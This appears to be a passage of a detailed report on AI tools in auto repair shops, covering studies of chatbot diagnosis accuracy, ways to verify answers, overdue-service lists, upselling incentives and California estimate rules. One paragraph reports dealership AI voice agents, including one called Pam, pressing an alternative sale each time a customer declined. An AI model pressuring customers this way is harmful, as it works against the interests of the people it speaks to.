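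GPT-5.4 did best overall, though a smaller model from its own family graded the answers, which may have inflated its score. Phone repair was the hardest subject. The grading model rated fewer than a quarter of the phone answers from Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 as safe. Missing battery warnings were a common reason for answers being rated unsafe.

Even GPT-5.4 often gave long checklists that didn't make clear which step mattered most. It sometimes recommended running disk-repair software before the owner had copied a failing drive, which risks losing the data permanently. A mechanic would make a similar mistake by clearing a car's trouble code before saving the readings the computer stored with it.

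The study included no cars, and a phone owner on Reddit needs more warnings than a trained technician does. Each model answered only once, with no follow-up questions. One finding may even favor Mastertech.ai. The models did badly on faults in Apple's Face ID, for which much of the necessary information and software comes only from Apple. A tool with licensed documents from carmakers should have less of that trouble.

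Mechanics who read chatbots' car advice have been more positive. Scrap Car Comparison, a British vehicle-scrappage firm, asked ChatGPT, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft Copilot about common faults. Tim Singer, a workshop manager at one of its partner garages, graded the answers and told WhichCar that none would endanger a motorist. According to Auto Express' *Car-tifical intelligence?*, ChatGPT gave the soundest and most detailed advice. In Garage Talk's *Can we trust AI with car repair diagnosis and advice?*, another mechanic called ChatGPT's answers to three questions "broadly accurate".

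But nobody diagnosed a car in either exercise. A mechanic reading an answer can judge whether the suggested causes are plausible, but a lean code has several plausible causes, such as an intake leak, a bad airflow sensor or a weak fuel pump.

### Finding a fault with a known cause

A better test uses a fault that somebody has already found. The nearest example on real vehicles is *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, in which researchers at Volvo Autonomous Solutions and two universities tested AI agents on 12 software faults that engineers had already fixed in driverless trucks. A team of agents received the original fault report, the truck's recorded data and the program code from just before the repair. The team's top three explanations pointed to the faulty file in 10 of the 12 cases. A single agent using the same model, Claude Sonnet 5, did so in 8 cases, at a typical cost of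 $0.94 per case compared with $8.69 for the team.

The agents were better at finding the right file than at explaining the fault. Two Volvo engineers compared the agents' explanations with the known repairs. One engineer accepted at least one explanation in 9 cases and the other in 4, although both used the same written scale. In three cases the agents found the right area of the code, but neither engineer accepted their explanation of the fault.

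Twelve software faults from one company's trucks are little evidence about worn parts in family cars. *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more artificial test that did involve an engine. Researchers trained four models to recognize six types of fault that they had deliberately introduced in a gasoline-engine case study. One of the models, a small version of Google's Gemma, correctly identified 31 of 38 recordings, or 82 percent. It only had to choose among the six types of fault it had trained on, whereas a car in a shop can have a fault that isn't on any list.

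Marozzo and Liò (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, tested AI diagnosis in a way closer to how a technician uses a chat. They took 100 solved mechanical, electrical and hydraulic problems from technical forums and had a second AI model play the person with the broken machine. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3 out of 100 when it answered straight away, and 79.2 with a procedure that kept several possible causes open and asked an average of about five questions. An answer that named the right subsystem but the wrong component could still get about 75, so these scores are not percentages of correct diagnoses.

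The researchers also calculated the scores the model would have received if it had always chosen the best cause it considered. The direct answers would have risen to 81.2 and the more elaborate procedure to 89.2. So the model often considered a good answer but chose a worse one. A technician should therefore read the alternatives too, even when the explanation for the first suggestion is convincing.

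How the technician words the question also matters. Marozzo and Liò added a plausible but wrong guess from the user to 10 of the problems, and in 2 of them their system gave that guess as its diagnosis. In one of the Volvo cases, the person reporting the fault blamed the truck's speed control, and all three of the single agent's explanations followed that theory and missed the defect. The technician with the lean code will probably get a more useful reply by typing "P0171, rough idle, no smoke from the intake" than by asking whether the airflow sensor is bad.

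A shop should test an AI's diagnosis before fitting a part, because the first answer can be wrong. *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (McCabe, Lukens and Huang, 2026) tested 12 models on sensor readings from a simulated espresso machine with nine possible faults. The best model's first diagnosis was right 61 percent of the time. The three most efficient models needed fewer than two attempts on average, compared with five for guessing at random without repeating a guess. The simulation reported whether each attempt was right, but a shop that finds out by fitting a part has to pay for the part.

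McCabe and colleagues also measured how much a model's first diagnosis varied for the same problem. When it varied a lot, the models needed 4.85 attempts on average, compared with 2.46 when it was more consistent. A technician can check for this warning sign by asking the same question in two or three new chats. If the first suggestion keeps changing, the software is close to guessing, though even a suggestion that stays the same may be wrong.

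### Checking one answer

Suppose the chat recommends a new airflow sensor and cites a page from the carmaker's manual. Before anyone orders the sensor, the technician should:

1. Open the cited page and find the passage that supports the answer. If the chat gives no page, look up the carmaker's test plan for the code.
2. Compare the model year and engine on the page with the car's VIN. For a service bulletin, also check the production dates and whether a later bulletin has replaced it.
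3. Read the procedure from the beginning, including the warnings, and save the stored codes and readings.
4. Run a test that would give a different result if the suggested cause were wrong, and write the result on the repair order.
5. Order the part only if the result supports it. After the repair, run the same test again.

For the airflow sensor, the test in step 4 could be to hold the engine at a steady 2,500 revolutions per minute and compare the sensor's reading with the carmaker's figure. At that speed a small air leak is less likely to confuse the result. After the clean smoke test in the earlier example, the sensor had a 50 percent chance of being the cause. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80 percent of cars with a faulty sensor give a low reading in this test, and only 5 percent of the others do. If the reading is low, the probability becomes:

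P(sensor, given a low reading) = (0.50 × 0.80) / (0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.05) ≈ 94%

Ordering the sensor now would be a mistake in only about one car in seventeen. The shop can reduce these mistakes by checking the connector and wiring first, since a poor connection can also produce a low reading.

Most of the mistakes in the studies leave some trace in the answer itself:

| Mistake | What the technician sees | What to do |
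|---|---|---|
| Wrong variant | The page covers another year or engine, or a connector has the wrong number of pins | Enter the VIN and search again |
| Missing warning | The reply goes straight to the work, with nothing about fuel pressure, high voltage or airbags | Read the start of the carmaker's procedure |
| Plausible but untested cause | The reply blames or clears a part because of its age or because the fault is common | Find a measurement that would settle it |
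| The technician's own guess | The first cause is the one the technician mentioned | Ask again in a new chat, giving only symptoms and test results |
| Steps in the wrong order | The reply recommends a part before any test, or gives a long list with no starting point | Start with the quickest test that separates the likeliest causes |

A technician can easily spot a wrong variant once the page is open. The description of the equipment also affects the answer. When De Silva and colleagues removed it from their questions, the accuracy of three models fell by 8.6 to 10.2 percent.

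A missed test is harder to notice because the reasoning for skipping it often sounds sensible. The Autopian's *Here's Why You Shouldn't Blindly Trust AI For Car Repair* discusses one writer's account of a car that wouldn't start. The writer thought the battery was an unlikely cause because it was nearly new. But a light left on overnight can drain a new battery, and measuring the voltage takes a minute.

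### Trying the tool on 50 closed jobs

Checking each answer protects the customer whose car is being repaired. A shop can also find out how often the tool is right by trying it on about 50 diagnostic jobs that the shop has already finished. The shop should take the jobs in the order they came in, because people tend to remember the unusual ones. It should leave out any job where the real cause is still in doubt.

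For each job, someone enters only what the shop knew at the start: the car's details, the customer's complaint, the codes and any first readings. The complaint should be the version from check-in, since a technician may have rewritten it after finding the fault. The person then saves the tool's first three suggestions.

The shop also has to decide beforehand what counts as a correct answer. If the cause was a split hose and the tool suggested an intake leak, one person might accept that and another might not, as the two Volvo engineers showed. A workable rule is to accept a suggestion if following it would have led to the same repair without an unnecessary part. "Intake leak" would be accepted because a smoke test would have found the split hose. Two people should grade the answers separately and then discuss any disagreements.

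Suppose the first suggestion is right in 36 of the 50 jobs, or 72 percent. With so few jobs, luck could have moved the figure quite far in either direction. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of long-run success rates that fit the result reasonably well:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.72, n is 50, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval, which gives a range of about 58 to 83 percent. Tools that are right 60 percent and 80 percent of the time could both produce this result. If the shop tried 200 jobs and again got 72 percent, the range would narrow to about 65 to 78 percent.

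The average may also hide a large difference between easy and hard jobs. The 36 successes might be 30 out of 35 common faults and 6 out of 15 unusual ones, which is 86 percent on the jobs where technicians need the least help and 40 percent on the others. With only 15 unusual jobs, the 40 percent would be very uncertain, with a range of about 20 to 64 percent.

These figures would mean little if the repair orders that Mastertech.ai searches already included the 50 jobs. For any job that is included, the software may find the same complaint with the repair recorded beside it. The shop would then be testing whether the tool can find an old record, which won't exist for the next car that comes in. The shop may not be able to pick out its own jobs in the Shop Connect database, because the shared records have no VIN or shop name.

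The Volvo researchers dealt with this problem by hiding the repair and everything that came after it from the agents. A repair shop could run its test before connecting its records to Mastertech.ai, or ask AutoVitals to exclude the 50 jobs. If neither is possible, it can run the test on cars as they come in. Someone asks the tool when the car arrives and saves the reply, the technician diagnoses the car without seeing that reply, and the shop checks whether the reply was right once the car is fixed. This takes longer, but the answer cannot be in the database because nobody knows it yet.

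Even if the test was sound, a score of 72 percent doesn't show that the tool helps. The shop should give the same 50 descriptions to a technician who did not work on those cars and who can use the usual manuals but not the tool. Suppose the technician's first suggestion is right in 33 jobs, compared with 36 for the tool. If both were right in 28 jobs, the tool alone was right in 8 and the technician alone in 5. Thirteen coin tosses produce eight or more heads about 29 percent of the time, so this is little evidence that the tool is better. Luck would be a poor explanation for a split of 11 to 2, because 11 or more heads come up only about 1 percent of the time.

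The shop most needs to know whether its technicians do better with the tool than without it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) lists several ways to set up such a comparison. Choosing at random whether to use the tool on each job suits a small shop best. The advisor tosses a coin when a car comes in for diagnosis, and the technician uses Mastertech.ai only if the coin lands heads. The shop then compares the jobs done with and without the tool on how long diagnosis took and how often the first repair fixed the car.

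If technicians diagnosed each car without the tool and then again with it, the second attempt would benefit from the thinking they had already done. Technicians may also get better at using the software over time, or start to check its answers less carefully, so the shop should look at the early and late jobs separately. Using a coin toss to decide which of fifty cars are diagnosed with the tool would put only about 25 in each group, enough to reveal a very large difference but not a modest one, so the shop would have to keep assigning cars this way for several months.

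## Recommending overdue maintenance and writing the estimate

While the technician looks for the cause of the warning light, the service advisor may offer the driver other work. Suppose Mastertech.ai lists a brake fluid change as overdue for her car. The software can recommend this before anyone has looked at the fluid, because it compares the car's records with the carmaker's schedule. A single missing record can therefore make the recommendation wrong.

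### Calculating what is overdue

The calculation needs the carmaker's interval for the service, the mileage when a garage last did it, and the mileage today. AutoVitals has not published Mastertech.ai's method, but the basic arithmetic is simple:

Mileage when due = mileage at the last recorded service + interval

Miles overdue = current mileage − mileage when due

In this invented example, the carmaker calls for new brake fluid every 30,000 miles. The last recorded change was at 31,000 miles, which made the next one due at 61,000. The car now has 68,000 miles, so the list shows the service as 7,000 miles overdue.

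But another garage changed the fluid at 60,000 miles and never reported it to CARFAX. The next change isn't due until 90,000 miles, so the driver doesn't need the service, even though the software's arithmetic was correct.

The advisor could catch this by asking, "Has any other garage worked on your car since it had about 31,000 miles, and do you have the invoice?" That works better than asking when she last had her brake fluid changed, because many people who forget a fluid change still remember the garage. If she has no invoice, the advisor can call the garage.

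Many schedules also set a time limit, and the service is due at whichever limit the car reaches first. A car that covers 5,000 miles a year takes six years to reach a 30,000-mile interval. If the carmaker sets a limit of three years, the fluid service is due after 15,000 miles. The software therefore has to do the same calculation with dates.

Carmakers often publish two schedules. The normal one is for ordinary driving, and the severe one has shorter intervals for hard use, such as towing, long idling, repeated short trips or driving in extreme heat or dust. Suppose the severe schedule for this car halves the brake-fluid interval to 15,000 miles. The result at 68,000 miles then depends on both the schedule and the missing record:

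| Schedule | Using the recorded change at 31,000 | Using the actual change at 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, every 30,000 miles | 7,000 miles overdue | 22,000 miles to go |
| Severe, every 15,000 miles | 22,000 miles overdue | 7,000 miles to go |

The VIN identifies the engine but not how the owner drives, so the advisor has to ask about that. AutoVitals' description of Mastertech.ai doesn't mention which schedule the software uses, but a shop can find out by comparing a few of the software's lists with the owner's manuals. The choice matters because a shop that applied the severe schedule to every customer would sell more services and could support each one with a page from the carmaker.

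If there is no record of a brake-fluid change, the software has to assume a starting point to calculate how overdue the service is. The service is 38,000 miles overdue counting from the first scheduled change, at 30,000 miles, but 8,000 miles overdue counting from the second, at 60,000. "No record found" would be more accurate than either figure.

Records can also cause the software to leave a service the car needs off the list, for example if a garage only topped up the fluid and the software reads the invoice as a full change.

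### How often the list could be wrong

The share of wrong recommendations depends on how often garages report their work and how well owners maintain their cars. Suppose 100 cars have passed the point where a fluid change was due, 50 of them have had it done, and garages report 70 percent of the changes they make. Then 35 changes are on record and 15 are not. The list includes those 15 cars along with the 50 that are overdue, so 15 of its 65 recommendations, or 23 percent, are wrong.

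Now suppose the owners are more careful and 80 of them had the fluid changed, but garages failed to report 24 of those changes. The list flags those 24 cars along with the 20 that are really overdue, so 55 percent of its 44 flags are wrong. If the same share of changes goes unreported, the percentage of wrong flags rises as more owners keep up with maintenance.

These percentages are invented, and a shop's regular customers should fare much better because the shop has its own records of their cars. The advisor most needs to ask a new customer who has a folder of invoices. ARI, another software company, tells shops in *AI Predictive Care* that predicted work may turn out to be unnecessary and that its predictions become more useful as the records become more complete.

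Sometimes a shop can test the fluid instead. Brake fluid absorbs water as it ages, and an inexpensive tester can estimate how much it contains. S&P Global (2026) describes a device from the parts brand Febi that analyzes samples of engine oil or transmission fluid and reports their condition. A bad reading gives the advisor a reason to recommend new fluid, whatever the service records show. The carmaker's replacement interval still applies if the reading is good.

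Some recommendations may not come from the carmaker's schedule. According to AutoVitals, Mastertech.ai also uses "real-world repair data" to identify overdue services, but the company doesn't explain how. The data could show that a certain hose tends to fail early on one engine, which would be useful to an owner, or only that shops often sell a service at a certain mileage. CBT News, a trade outlet for car dealers, lists brake-fluid changes among the preventive services that dealerships sell beyond the carmaker's minimum requirements. Before telling a customer that her car is "overdue" for a service, an advisor needs to know whether it is in the carmaker's schedule.

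### Drafting the estimate

Once the advisor has decided what to recommend, the software can help price it. The price of a repair is usually the labor guide's hours multiplied by the shop's hourly rate, plus the parts at the shop's selling price and any fees. For example, a brake-fluid change that takes 0.8 hours at $150 an hour and uses $20 of fluid costs $140.

The slow part of writing an estimate is working out everything the job needs. If an advisor prices a water pump but forgets the gasket and the coolant, the shop has to call the customer back with a higher figure or absorb the cost. Mastertech.ai drafts estimates from past repair orders, presumably by finding similar jobs on similar cars and proposing the same parts and labor. AutoTechIQ has a similar tool, AutoQuoteIQ. According to S&P Global, it launched in March 2026 and helps shops write estimates using their own past data and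 millions of work orders.

Past orders from other shops can help a shop decide what to include in an estimate, but they can't be used to set prices because AutoVitals removes the invoice amounts from the repair orders that shops share. Prices have to come from the shop's own system or a parts supplier. The price a customer pays for a part can also differ a lot from its cost to the shop. *Reducing Moral Hazard in Employment Relationships* (Jackson and Schneider, 2013) gives an example from a US repair chain, in which a job needs a part that cost the chain $10 and half an hour's labor at $70 an hour. The customer would pay about $90, with $35 listed as labor and $55 as parts.

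Mistakes can be more expensive when an estimate combines jobs. On some engines the water pump sits behind the timing belt, so a technician who replaces the belt has already done most of the work of reaching the pump. Suppose the labor guide allows 4.0 hours for the belt, 4.5 for the pump, and 4.8 for both together. Adding the two separate times would give 8.5 hours, which is 3.7 too many. At $150 an hour, the customer would pay $555 too much.

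An advisor should therefore check the total labor and the individual lines, and confirm that the part numbers fit the vehicle's VIN. The technician will discover a forgotten gasket during the repair but may never notice 3.7 extra hours on the bill.

### Services "commonly sold together"

AutoVitals hasn't said how Mastertech.ai finds the related services it suggests, but a simple method would be to count how often services appear together on past repair orders. Suppose a database has 10,000 repair orders, and 1,000 of them are for front brake pads. Of those 1,000 orders, 40 percent (400) also include a brake-fluid change, compared with 5 percent (450) of the other 9,000. Brake-fluid changes are eight times as common when the customer is buying pads, so the software would suggest one whenever an advisor prices pads.

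The count doesn't include how many of those 400 cars needed new fluid. The count would be the same whether all of them needed it or none did and the advisors were good at selling it. Shops sell services together for several reasons, and only some relate to the car's condition.

| Why shops sell them together | Example | What would justify it for this car |
|---|---|---|
| One repair affects the other | Wheel alignment after new steering parts | The carmaker's procedure calls for it |
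| The jobs share labor | Water pump with a timing belt | The pump is worn, or replacing it now saves more than it costs |
| The services tend to fall due together | Air filter and spark plugs | Each one is due on its own schedule |
| Advisors usually offer both | Fuel-system cleaning with an oil change | A symptom, a test result or an entry in the schedule |

If the inspection finds thin brake pads on the driver's car, the software could suggest new brake fluid for two reasons: the records make it look overdue, and other customers often buy it with pads. Neither reason involves the fluid in her car, which was changed 8,000 miles ago, though an advisor could easily take them as strong evidence.

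As with diagnostic rankings, the suggestions can reinforce themselves, because each sale of two services together raises the count used for later suggestions. A shop can limit this by having advisors write down why they added each related service, which would expose poor reasons such as "customer is already buying pads."

### How Euro Car Doctor uses its list

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article in the repair-shop trade magazine Ratchet+Wrench, describes how Tony Perez's Euro Car Doctor, which has shops in Irvine and Costa Mesa, California, was using a list of overdue services in February. The article doesn't name his software, but part of it works much like Mastertech.ai, comparing a car's CARFAX history with the manufacturer's maintenance schedule before the customer arrives.

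Perez gives his advisors a script. When a new customer books an oil change, the advisor says the shop is looking forward to seeing her and asks for her license plate or VIN to research the car's history. By the time she arrives, the software has sorted the services by color. Red services need doing or are past due, gray ones will be due within the next oil change, and green ones don't need doing.

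The advisor also tells her at least twice that the shop will never recommend anything her car doesn't need. Perez explains the repetition: "I need to psychologically start to program this in your mind."

He wanted the software because his shops were mostly selling urgent repairs and he saw a chance to sell more maintenance. He says customers agree to more work when they can see that the recommendation comes from the manufacturer, and that sorting the work by priority keeps them from feeling that the shop has given them a lot of random jobs. They can have the red items done now and come back for the rest. The software also gives advisors at different locations the same process and makes the job easier for new advisors to learn. Ratchet+Wrench gives no sales or approval figures, so it is unclear how much difference the list made.

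The software can also help with diagnosis. It prompts advisors with questions for the customer and summarizes the answers. The technician might then learn that the light came on a month ago and that the car vibrates only at freeway speeds, rather than getting a repair order with only "diag" on it. Those details would help with the driver's lean code.

One weakness of the color scheme is that red covers two kinds of evidence. Perez wants advisors to concentrate on safety problems such as worn brakes or a leaking water pump, which a technician can see. The driver's brake fluid would also be red, but because of a gap in the records. A shop could avoid the confusion by labeling the first kind "found today" and the second "due according to our records."

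As the article describes it, Perez's script also includes a request for the license plate but not for invoices from other garages. Asking for them would take a few seconds and make the promise about unnecessary work easier to keep.

Euro Car Doctor's software also gives advisors "rebuttals" suited to the customer's needs and budget. If a customer says she can't afford the work this month, suggesting that she put off the less urgent items may help her. But if she says, "I think somebody did that last year," she is giving the advisor information missing from the records, and the advisor should look into it before trying to persuade her.

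Sales targets can make that harder. Tekion, which sells software to dealerships, advises service managers to check each morning how much each advisor uses the AI, how often its recommendations are accepted, and how much revenue they bring in. It then advises managers to coach advisors who are well below average. An advisor who finds the driver's old invoice and takes brake fluid off the list could look worse on those measures. If the shop also recorded why advisors removed items, it could credit them for catching errors and see how often the list is wrong.

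### The advice from Consumer Reports

Consumer Reports' *How Car Dealerships Are Using AI to Upsell Service* looks at the same kind of selling from the customer's side. Michael Crossen, who manages the organization's auto testing, advises owners to pay only for the scheduled services in the owner's manual, which the article says are all a car needs in most cases. If a dealership recommends something else, the owner should ask why, as there may be a good reason. If an expensive repair sounds reasonable, a second opinion from another shop can still be worth getting.

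The article is about dealerships, and much of it covers AI voice agents that book appointments and promote extra work over the phone. In demonstration calls, an agent named Pam was polite but offered an alternative every time a customer gave a reason for declining. By contrast, independent shops received excellent scores for honesty, quality of work, repair time and communication in Consumer Reports' survey of repair shops. The article is therefore poor evidence that independent shops mislead their customers, though its advice about the manual applies at any shop.

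Perez and Crossen both treat the manufacturer's schedule as the standard. At Euro Car Doctor, the shop looks up the schedule, compares it with the car's service history and shows the customer the result, whereas Crossen wants the owner to look it up herself. The driver could do that and still agree to a brake fluid change, since the manual calls for one every 30,000 miles. To avoid paying for the same service twice, she also needs to know when someone last changed the fluid.

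### What undercover tests of garages have found

A customer who buys an unnecessary airflow sensor will probably find out, because the warning light will come back on, but she may not find out that a brake fluid change was unnecessary, because her car will stop just as well whether the old fluid was worn out or nearly new. Economists call services like the fluid change credence goods, meaning that buyers often can't tell even afterwards whether they needed them. Iowa State University's *The economics of the automotive repair trade* explains that reputation solves only part of this problem. Customers may come to suspect a shop that keeps recommending too much work, but that can take many visits.

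Researchers have tested how often garages get it wrong by bringing in cars with known faults. In *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services*, Schneider (2012) describes taking a test car undercover to 40 garages. The car had a disconnected battery cable and low coolant, and he told the mechanics that it sometimes failed to start. Twenty-seven garages told him about the cable, but only 11 mentioned the coolant, although running low can ruin an engine. Ten recommended expensive repairs that the car clearly didn't need, such as a new battery or starter motor. Pew Research Center's *Expert Opinions* (2007) noted at the time that only 20 percent of the shops deserved a passing grade by Schneider's standards.

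He also tested whether garages would take more care with a customer who might return. The undercover visitors posed as either one-time or potential repeat customers, but this made no significant difference.

A Canadian test had similar results. The Automobile Protection Association, a consumer group, and the television program W5 loosened the battery cable on two cars that were otherwise in perfect condition, then took them to 19 randomly chosen shops. According to CTV News, six shops found and tightened the cable. Four missed it but did no unnecessary work, three recommended unnecessary work, and six did unnecessary work and charged for it, with one bill coming to $507.

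Charging for work that was never done seems to be less common. Rasch and Waibel (2015), in *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market*, used tests in which Germany's automobile club compared the number of repairs billed with the number of faults fixed. Six of 124 garages, about 5 percent, had charged for more than they fixed. Garages in financial trouble were more likely to do this, and those with more competitors nearby were less likely, but six cases are too few to give those patterns much weight.

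All of these tests predate today's AI tools, and two of them used a loose battery cable, a fault that a maintenance schedule would never reveal. In Schneider's test, more garages missed a real problem than recommended an unnecessary repair, so selling from a maintenance list would be a poor substitute for inspecting the car. Software that learns from past repair orders could also learn to recommend unnecessary repairs like the ones in these tests.

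### Prompts, commissions and sales

The closest evidence on how prompts affect a shop's sales comes from paper checklists. Jackson and Schneider studied 11 shops in one US chain. The owner asked mechanics at three of the shops to inspect cars with a checklist and hand in the completed forms. The trials lasted from 11 days to about a month, and the mechanics in them used the checklist on 214 of 655 visits. Their revenue rose by about 20 percent, then returned to its old level when the trials ended and they stopped using the forms.

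The mechanics did more repairs and worked longer hours, which suggests that they were inspecting cars more carefully and finding more problems. The chain operated in a state that didn't require safety inspections, so many of the cars may not have had a thorough check recently. But the researchers measured revenue and not whether each repair was necessary, so some of the extra work may have been of little use to the customer.

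When a mechanic's commission rose by one percentage point, revenue rose by about 12 percent as mechanics shifted toward more expensive repairs, without any increase in the number of repairs or hours. The checklist raised revenue more among mechanics on higher commissions.

Like the checklist, an overdue-service list reminds staff of work they might have forgotten, but it doesn't require anyone to look at the car. A shop that pays advisors a commission on sales from the list also gives them an incentive to recommend the work, so it should watch closely for unnecessary services.

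### Letting the customer see the schedule

Showing the customer the OEM schedule could protect her from some of this. She can see the interval for changing brake fluid and compare it with her manual, rather than relying on the advisor's word. An advisor who wants to sell a fuel-system cleaning also has to explain why the schedule doesn't list it.

The schedule can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing, because an item marked in red under the carmaker's name looks more like a fact about the car than an advisor's opinion does. CARFAX Canada offers shops its reports, which include OEM schedules, as "third-party validation" for their recommendations. It claims that six in ten car owners are more likely to have additional work done if the shop backs it up with CARFAX Canada data. Such data is useful to an owner whose service really is overdue, but it could also persuade the driver to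 replace good brake fluid.

Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much the shop shows her. "Brake fluid: 7,000 miles overdue" gives her nothing to check. A more useful entry would be "Carmaker's normal schedule: every 30,000 miles. Last change we can find: 31,000 miles, from CARFAX. Have you had it changed since?" She might then remember the other garage without the advisor having to ask.

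### California's rules on estimates

State law can also limit what a shop does with its list. In California, Section 9884.9 of the Business and Professions Code (2023) generally requires a shop to give the customer a written estimate for parts and labor and get her authorization before starting work. If the job will cost more than the estimate, the shop needs her consent before doing the extra work. If she consents by phone, the advisor must record the date and time, who agreed, the number called, and the additional parts, labor and cost.

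A shop can do certain routine maintenance without a written estimate if the customer authorizes the work and it is either free or has a total price that the shop has clearly displayed or that she has seen and acknowledged. *Section 9880.1* of the same code (2024) lists the services that qualify. They include changing engine oil, transmission fluid, power steering fluid and coolant, as well as topping off fluids, but not changing brake fluid. The state regulator, the Bureau of Automotive Repair, explains in *Preventative Maintenance Services* that a repair outside the list still requires a written estimate, so a California shop would need to write one before changing the driver's brake fluid.

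The regulations in the Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Tear Down Disclosure Requirements for Automotive Repair Dealers* (2025) require the shop to describe each repair on the estimate in nontechnical words that a person with no special knowledge would understand. If the technician has to take part of the engine apart to find an air leak, the shop must first give the customer an estimate for that work, including the cost of putting everything back together. FenderBender's *California Bureau of Automotive Repair Updates Write It Right Guide* (2026) reports that the regulator has since clarified that the estimate needs to describe only the general area the shop will take apart, not every part it will remove.

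A shop needs the customer's permission even for free work. *Complaint Case Studies* (Thomas, 2025), a presentation by a Bureau official, describes a customer who had an oil change, tire rotation and inspection under a prepaid maintenance contract. The estimate valued the work at $116. At home, she found that the invoice valued it at $222, partly because the shop had replaced the engine air filter without asking. The shop should have told her and obtained her authorization, even though the work cost her nothing. In another of Thomas' cases, a dealership's service writer approved additional repairs on the customer's behalf, which the regulations don't allow.

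The same rules apply when an advisor clicks on a service that software suggests. If the driver has approved new brake pads and the advisor then adds brake fluid because the two often sell together, the shop has to go back to her with the new total.

These rules make sure she knows the price and agrees to the work, but a shop could follow them all and still sell her a second brake-fluid change within 8,000 miles. The Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Maintenance and repairs* page advises owners to keep a copy of every service record. If she kept her 60,000-mile invoice in the glove box, she could show the advisor that the fluid isn't due.

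## Licensing manufacturer data and sharing repair orders

Mastertech.ai looks up data that carmakers own, such as the brake-fluid interval and the test plan for trouble code P0171. It also provides repair orders written by shops, which show what fixed the same fault before. A shop that signs up gets access to both and shares its own repair orders in return. AutoVitals' terms of use, dated July 15, 2026, set the conditions. A shop accepts them by signing a separate contract, the AutoVitals Software and Service Agreement, and by using the product.

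### The carmakers' documents

The terms include copyright notices for 13 carmakers, and some of the notices limit what a shop can do with the documents.

| Carmaker | Conditions in the notice |
|---|---|
| Chrysler (FCA), General Motors, Hyundai, Volkswagen | None beyond naming the source or the license |
| Ford, Honda, Mazda, Nissan | No copying without permission |
| Jaguar, Land Rover, Volvo | No copying or passing on without permission; repair times are for work outside the dealer network only |
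| Subaru | No copying or passing on without permission; US users only |
| Toyota, including Lexus and Scion | For professional technicians in the US, Canada and Mexico |

BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Kia are not on the list, but their documents could still be in the product, since some carmakers may not insist on a notice. The Volkswagen notice names Volkswagen Group of America, which also sells Audis, but doesn't mention Audi. A shop that repairs many German cars can check coverage by looking up several during the demonstration.

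The territorial limits matter mostly near a border. A Detroit business with a second shop in Windsor, Ontario, could use Toyota's procedures at both shops but Subaru's only in Detroit, because Subaru's notice excludes Canada. The notice also excludes Mexico and all US territories except Guam, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands.

The limits on copying affect every shop. To show that brake fluid is due, an advisor might attach the carmaker's schedule to the inspection report, which would require permission for several makes. Writing "every 30,000 miles" on the estimate is much less likely to cause trouble. The terms also forbid searching the platform with any software other than AutoVitals' own or an ordinary web browser. A shop therefore can't let its own AI agent search the platform, and someone has to type in any old jobs used to test the product.

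AutoVitals licenses the whole product only for "personal, non-commercial purposes", and another clause bans using it for any commercial purpose or for the benefit of a third party. A shop that charges to diagnose a customer's car with it is using it for both prohibited purposes.

AutoVitals almost certainly doesn't mean this, because it sells the product to businesses and the same terms describe shops using it to diagnose cars. The wording probably came from a template for consumer websites, which would also explain why the terms require users to be at least 13 years old. Mastertech.ai once planned an app for car owners, so the text may be left over from that.

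If the terms conflict with the signed Agreement, the Agreement normally prevails, so one that permits business use would normally override the terms' non-commercial wording. If the Agreement doesn't mention business use, there is no conflict, and the non-commercial wording still applies. AutoVitals is unlikely to sue a customer for using Mastertech.ai to repair cars, but it can revoke the license, and a shop that breaks the terms has to cover certain costs for AutoVitals. One sentence in the Agreement allowing the shop to use Mastertech.ai in its repair business would solve the problem.

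### Where the documents come from

Carmakers' procedures may reach Mastertech.ai through another company. AutoVitals says the content is licensed from carmakers "and other third parties", and its product page names one of those third parties, MOTOR, as the publisher of the labor guides.

MOTOR, owned by the media company Hearst, also sells many of the other kinds of documents that Mastertech.ai searches. CollisionWeek's *MOTOR Announces TruTech Service Information Solution* (2023) describes a MOTOR product with repair procedures, wiring diagrams, trouble codes, maintenance schedules and service bulletins. MOTOR said the information was available within days of the carmaker publishing it.

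AutoVitals hasn't said whether Mastertech.ai gets its manuals from MOTOR. If the first two digits in the license numbers for Hyundai (HMA13004) and Nissan (MNA15007) are years, the licenses date from 2013 and 2015, long before Mastertech.ai released its app, and an older company probably holds them. This is a guess, but shops have a practical reason to ask where the manuals come from. If a supplier loses its license for one make or stops working with AutoVitals, those manuals could disappear from the product in the middle of a contract.

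The repair-information publisher ALLDATA has similar agreements with most carmakers and publishes their procedures without rewriting them. Mastertech.ai's chat uses a language model to reword the procedures, so the shop also needs to be able to open the originals.

### How independent shops get repair information

Shops can also get repair information directly from carmakers. The National Automotive Service Task Force (NASTF) brings carmakers and independent repairers together to fix gaps in repair information, tools and training. Its website links to each carmaker's service site, where some material is free and some requires a subscription.

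According to NASTF's *Accessing OE Service Information*, a technician who finds that a wiring diagram is missing from the carmaker's site can file a service information request, and NASTF takes it up with the carmaker. If that fails, the technician can ask for a review, and after that the dispute can go to arbitration or to government agencies. NASTF had 53,231 members in January 2026.

The process is based on a 2008 agreement in which carmakers agreed to give independent shops the repair information they give their dealers, in a reasonably equivalent way. Federal emissions rules already required this for some systems, and the agreement extended it to the rest of the car. Carmakers also agreed to give toolmakers the information they need to build diagnostic tools.

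Key codes and anti-theft systems have stricter rules because thieves could use the same information. NASTF vets technicians and locksmiths before they can get these codes, and most requests need a form showing that the customer authorized the work. A technician with access to Mastertech.ai would still have to register with NASTF to get the codes.

Buying service manuals from each carmaker separately is expensive for a shop that repairs many makes. *Closing Shop* (Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly, 2026) found that every brand except Tesla charges thousands of dollars a year for them. A product that combines manuals from a dozen carmakers can save a general repair shop money even if its AI is only average.

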